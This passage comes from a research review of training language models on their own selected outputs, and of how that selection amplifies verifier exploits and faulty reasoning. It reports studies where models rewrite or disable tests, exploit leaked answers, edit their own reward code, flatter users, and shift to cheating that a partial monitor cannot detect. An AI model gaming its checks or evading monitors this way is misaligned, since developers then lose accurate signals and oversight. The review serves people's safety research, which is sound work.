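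The method needs one saved checkpoint and no extra computation when the model is in use. Most tests used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters, trained on existing datasets instead of their own successful attempts.

Mixing weights may reduce quality more outside mathematics. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested a related way of mixing weights on creative writing, where variety rose by 27% and quality fell by 6%. The paper's own method resets only some layers to their pretrained values, which increased variety at similar quality. It also raised pass@k on grade-school maths problems that the fine-tuned model had got wrong, but almost any change to a model will fix some problems selected because the model had failed them.

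### When variety is not worth buying

Variety helps when the user can make several attempts and recognise a good one. In Gurung and colleagues' tests with the shorter token limit, the base model scored 21.8% with one attempt, compared with 20.6% for GROOT. With eight attempts, GROOT scored 32.7% and the base model 29.4%. The one-attempt result is the relevant one for a product that shows a single answer and has no tests to run.

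GROOT helps little on very easy or very hard problems. The base model already solved 97.7% of one benchmark's easy problems within 64 attempts (pass@64), and on the other benchmark's hard problems GROOT raised pass@64 only from 2.0% to 2.4%. The gains came on problems of intermediate difficulty, such as the first benchmark's hard problems, where pass@64 rose from 20% to 28%.

Higher entropy doesn't always help, even when the model gets many attempts. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) varied how strongly the next-token loss concentrates probability, and found that the settings with the highest entropy did not give the best pass@k. In maths and programming, settings that favoured precision did better, and their outputs did not collapse into a single pattern.

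If reinforcement learning follows, the value of varied data depends on the model. Dang and colleagues prove, for a simplified problem with several equally good actions, that GRPO without a KL penalty ends up choosing only one of them. This is a reason to start with a varied model, though the variety may not last. After reinforcement learning, Gurung and colleagues' GROOT model based on Qwen still led on the frontier problems, with a pass@64 of 18.0 against 10.9 for the model trained on four independent samples. With Nemotron3-Nano-4B, the GROOT model led by 19.9 to 8.8 before reinforcement learning but finished at 31.0, against 33.3 for the model trained on independent samples. There the varied data mainly sped up training. The GROOT model reached a pass@8 of 40% on the validation problems after 48 training steps, while the other model took 64.

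## What happens when the score rewards the wrong thing?

Selection magnifies errors in the score. Suppose a coding model exploits a flaw in the verifier in 1 attempt in 100, and the exploit earns a higher score than any legitimate program. The chance that the best-scoring of 64 attempts is an exploit is $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. A model that learns to imitate the selected attempts perfectly will use the exploit in 47% of its ordinary attempts. If the developer repeats the process, about 30 of the next 64 attempts will be exploits, and nearly every selected attempt will be an exploit.

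With a pass-or-fail score, an exploit only ties with an honest success. The damage then depends on how often the model succeeds honestly.

| Honest successes | Exploits | Share of exploits in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of attempts | 1% of attempts | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| none | 1% | 100% |

The hardest problems therefore supply the most contaminated data. This complicates the usual advice to balance the training set, because capping the number of solutions from easy problems also raises the overall share of exploits.

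### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A milder version of this problem occurs even when the model doesn't cheat. A verifier that checks only the final answer passes any solution that gets it right, including one that does so by luck. Filtering with this verifier therefore doesn't change the share of lucky solutions among the correct ones.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to produce correct final answers. They recorded 131 flaws of six kinds. The most common (34 cases) was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a number that might be zero. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after steps that did not lead to it, which they call a miracle step.

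Many of the miracle steps probably occur because the model has memorized the answer. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Imitating these solutions trains a model to write derivations that have little to do with its answers.

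Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems because of how the researchers chose these questions.

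Drawing more samples doesn't eliminate solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions picked by best-of-*n*, weighted voting and two kinds of tree search. At every number of samples, more solutions had correct answers than sound reasoning, and faulty reasoning was more common on harder problems. They expect models that train on their own solutions to learn answers more than methods, but they didn't train any models to test this.

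In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers to multiple-choice logic questions, which it can get right by guessing. The starting model scored 45.6%. Fine-tuning on a random selection of its correct answers raised this to 48.3%, and fine-tuning on answers that a filter selected for sound reasoning raised it to 53.5%. The two trained models differ by about 12 of the 230 test questions. The faulty solutions seem to have made imitation less useful here, but not harmful.

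### Exploits that pass the filter

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that imitation can spread reward hacking to new tasks. They used expert iteration as well as PPO to train models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, starting with flattery of the user's political views. In a final task held out from training, a model could edit the code that computed its own reward. Models sometimes did this, though in well under 1% of attempts.

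Wang, Pham and colleagues measured the effect of filtering more directly. They hid the correct answer in each prompt, for instance disguised as a problem number, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning until it had partly learned to use the leak. They then either continued the reinforcement learning or sampled answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on a selection of them. In the table, an answer counts as honest if it stays correct when a wrong answer replaces the leaked one.

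| Training | Maths, honest | Maths, with leak | Code, honest | Code, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Random correct answers | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Correct answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 |
| Correct answers chosen by gradients | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| More reinforcement learning | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – |

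In programming, imitating random correct answers made the model worse at the real task and better at using the leak. In maths, it made the model slightly better at both. Continuing the reinforcement learning increased the model's use of the leak much more than imitation did, and in maths it nearly eliminated performance on the real task. The runs were not matched for the amount of training, so they don't show that imitation is safer per update.

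The two filters in the table look for hidden cheating. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks how early the model can give the rewarded answer. The gradient method calculates how training on each answer would change the model's weights, sorts the answers into two clusters by the direction of that change, and has a judge label 16 examples from each cluster. In maths, 88% of the answers the gradient method selected stayed correct when the hint was false, compared with 71% for TRACE. This improved on random selection, but both models remained far below the one that was never exposed to a leak.

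A small number of exploits can also stay inactive until later training. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a number puzzle in one program file and its test in another, and can edit both. The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, about 1.2% of which were cheats. They noticed that o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution, as the table of honest successes would lead us to expect.

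When GRPO was applied directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. The other six were then fine-tuned on the filtered solutions before GRPO was applied again. After fine-tuning, these models still almost never cheated, but several began to within 100 steps of GRPO, and two ended up cheating on over 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat. One of the worst affected models almost always disabled the test, whereas a model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target number. The filtered solutions seem to have taught a particular way to cheat.

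Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in sets of 2,000 solutions. With 5% cheats, three smaller models began cheating later than with 10% or 20%, and two of them also cheated less in the end. Since the amount of data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the cheats themselves matter. But the solutions came from a stronger model, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model that imitates only its own successes.

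### Filters with blind spots

A developer who knows about an exploit can remove it from the data, but selection then favours any exploits the filter misses. Say the filter catches an exploit that occurs once in 100 attempts but misses another that occurs once in 1,000. Best-of-64 picks the second exploit 6% of the time in the first round and, once the model has been trained to imitate those picks, 98% of the time in the second.

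Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained models on six small tasks with a monitor that could detect only some forms of cheating. In one task, the model earned extra reward for using any of four filler words, but the monitor recognised only three. When the researchers left flagged attempts out of reinforcement learning, the models kept cheating, but almost exclusively in ways the monitor could not detect.

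They also tested filtered imitation on a larger scale, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on stronger models' trajectories on programming tasks, half of which were cheats. A monitor that caught a fifth of the cheats would reduce their share of the data only from 50% to 44%. When every cheat was removed, the trained model cheated on fewer than about 5% of 99 new tasks. When a prompt told it to cheat, it did so on about 30% of them, the same as before training, so the honest examples had not made it more likely to resist that instruction.

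### Hacking learned from honest attempts

Even a perfect filter may not be enough if the developer changes the prompt between sampling and training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which they counted as a hack.

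The experiment had four steps:

1. Sample solutions with a system prompt that encourages the model to pass the tests at any cost. The model hacks in 28% of them.
2. Draw ten solutions per problem, select honest ones and remove any remaining hacks, checking by hand as well as with a judge model. This leaves 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, either with the original system prompt or without it.
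4. Test both models on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the original prompt hacked less than before, but the one trained without it hacked significantly more, even though none of the programs it had imitated contained a hack.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In the original setting, the prompt accounted for these thoughts. Training without the prompt taught the model to have them unprompted, and it sometimes acted on them when solving new problems. Training on the programs alone would test this explanation, but the study doesn't include such a run.

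The effect was weaker in other models. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. But in all of them, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack, and they tested it only on this kind of programming task.

It is still relevant to STaR, PROOF-Gen and GROOT, which all delete part of the prompt before training. None of those prompts encourages cheating, so the same harm may not follow. But filtering on outcomes would not show whether the model had learned an unwanted habit from the deleted text.

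Swapping the prompt between sampling and training can also help the developer. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, samples responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as though the prompts had permitted it. This prevented models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation code or flatter users, even though the training signal still rewarded such behaviour by mistake.

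### Is imitation safer than other reinforcement learning?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued that agents built by imitation have a safety advantage over agents trained by other reinforcement learning methods. Marks had in mind a Decision Transformer trained on people's attempts at a task and then prompted for a high return. Such an agent imitates a person who happened to score well, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever behaviour scores best, however strange.

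Accurate imitation has three advantages. The agent learns from recordings, so it does no damage while learning. The recordings also reflect things people care about that the score leaves out. If nobody in the data knocks over a vase, the agent probably won't either, even if the score doesn't penalise it. And an agent that rarely does anything new will rarely discover deception or reward hacking.

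The same caution keeps the agent close to the level of the best people in the data. To exceed that level, the agent has to act, add its own attempts to the data and train again. Marks argued that bad behaviour would still spread slowly, because a model of typical behaviour gives a low probability to an exploit discovered once. The exploit would need many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice it. The developer could slow the spread further by keeping a fixed share of human attempts, say half, in the data.

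How fast an exploit spreads depends on how strict the selection is. Suppose an exploit appears once in 10,000 attempts and always gets the top score. If each round imitates the top 5%, the exploit's frequency rises by a factor of 20 per round, from 0.01% to 0.2%, 4% and 80%, and then reaches 100%. If each round imitates the top half, the frequency only doubles each round and takes about 14 rounds to reach 100%. Mixing the top 5% with an equal number of human attempts reduces the growth to a factor of ten per round and caps the frequency at 50%, provided the people never use the exploit. The developer can therefore control the speed, but one who selects strictly to train faster may have only two or three rounds to notice the exploit.

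### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks distinguished three ways of requesting good performance. The first is to ask for a fixed return, such as 100. This is a modest request if honest attempts often earn 100. But if honest attempts never earn more than 90 and an exploit earns 100, the request amounts to asking for the exploit.

Another is to ask for a high percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th, and to raise the target as the returns improve. Marks favoured this option because it approximates a *quantilizer*, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of actions in some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Selecting the top fraction $q$ of a distribution $D$ can multiply the probability of any action by at most $1/q$:

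$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If every action does some hidden amount of harm, which may be zero, the expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. Picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as ordinary behaviour, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. Best-of-*n* has a similar limit, since it multiplies the probability of any attempt by at most *n*. In the opening example, that limit was 64% and the actual figure was 47%.

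The third way weights attempts in proportion to the exponential of their score, which gives the KL-penalised target, and it has no such limit. With a penalty weight of 1, an exploit that scores 10 gets about 8,100 times the weight of an honest attempt that scores 1. Marks was more nervous about this option.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and it weakens with repetition. Two rounds that each imitate the top 10% can make a rare action 100 times as likely. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

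Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in the form closest to filtered imitation, training networks on the human demonstrations that ranked highest under a deliberately wrong score. In a game where a car has to climb out of a valley, for example, the score rewarded being far to the right, so an optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.

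On all three tasks, imitating the top-scoring demonstrations gave better true performance than optimising the score. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, imitating only the top 1% was much better on a hopping robot, but selection was somewhat worse on the car and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied, but it had only 380 recorded games, so a shortage of data may have cancelled the benefit. These results give a developer who already has good demonstrations and distrusts the score a reason to consider imitating all of them.

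### Objections

Marks raised several objections to the argument. Repeated training can make deception look normal, and a preference for typical behaviour then protects it. A bad policy can also be statistically close to a good one. A model that cheats in 1% of attempts needs to move only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to cheat every time, or less than 0.01 nats per token over a 500-token answer. A model may also behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, even if it imitates well on familiar ones.

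Tomek Korbak, who later led the work on labelling pretraining text, replied that the improvement still depends on access to the real environment and its rewards. If a model only imagined whole trajectories, including their rewards, and trained on them, it would not change on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

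Marks agreed, and had always intended the agent to act in the environment. But the point limits how much safety imitation can add, because all the improvement over the original data comes from the score. If the score is wrong, the agent improves at the wrong thing. Korbak also noted that the exponential version treats lucky outcomes as though the agent could choose them.

The argument has also become weaker since 2022, because it depends on a starting distribution of decent human conduct, and developers now mostly train on attempts by language models. The solutions from o4-mini already contained cheats before any selection, so staying close to them would not have kept a model from cheating.

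### What has been tested since

Marks proposed comparing repeated imitation with other reinforcement learning, and with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, in settings where the score is known to be wrong. Some experiments would use small grid worlds in which the demonstrations show good behaviour but the score rewards a harmful shortcut. Others would use a fixed reward model for summaries, which earlier training had overfitted, and the Atari game Qbert, where a known bug gives unlimited points. Each experiment would test when the bad behaviour appears and whether it spreads suddenly or gradually.

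Nobody appears to have run these comparisons as proposed, so the central prediction, that repeated imitation starting from human behaviour gives people more time to notice a problem, remains untested. Carey's earlier tests used a single round of selection. Wang, Pham and colleagues found that one round of filtered imitation led to far less reliance on the leak than further reinforcement learning did, but they started from a model that had already begun to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues tracked how fast cheating spreads, but under GRPO rather than imitation.
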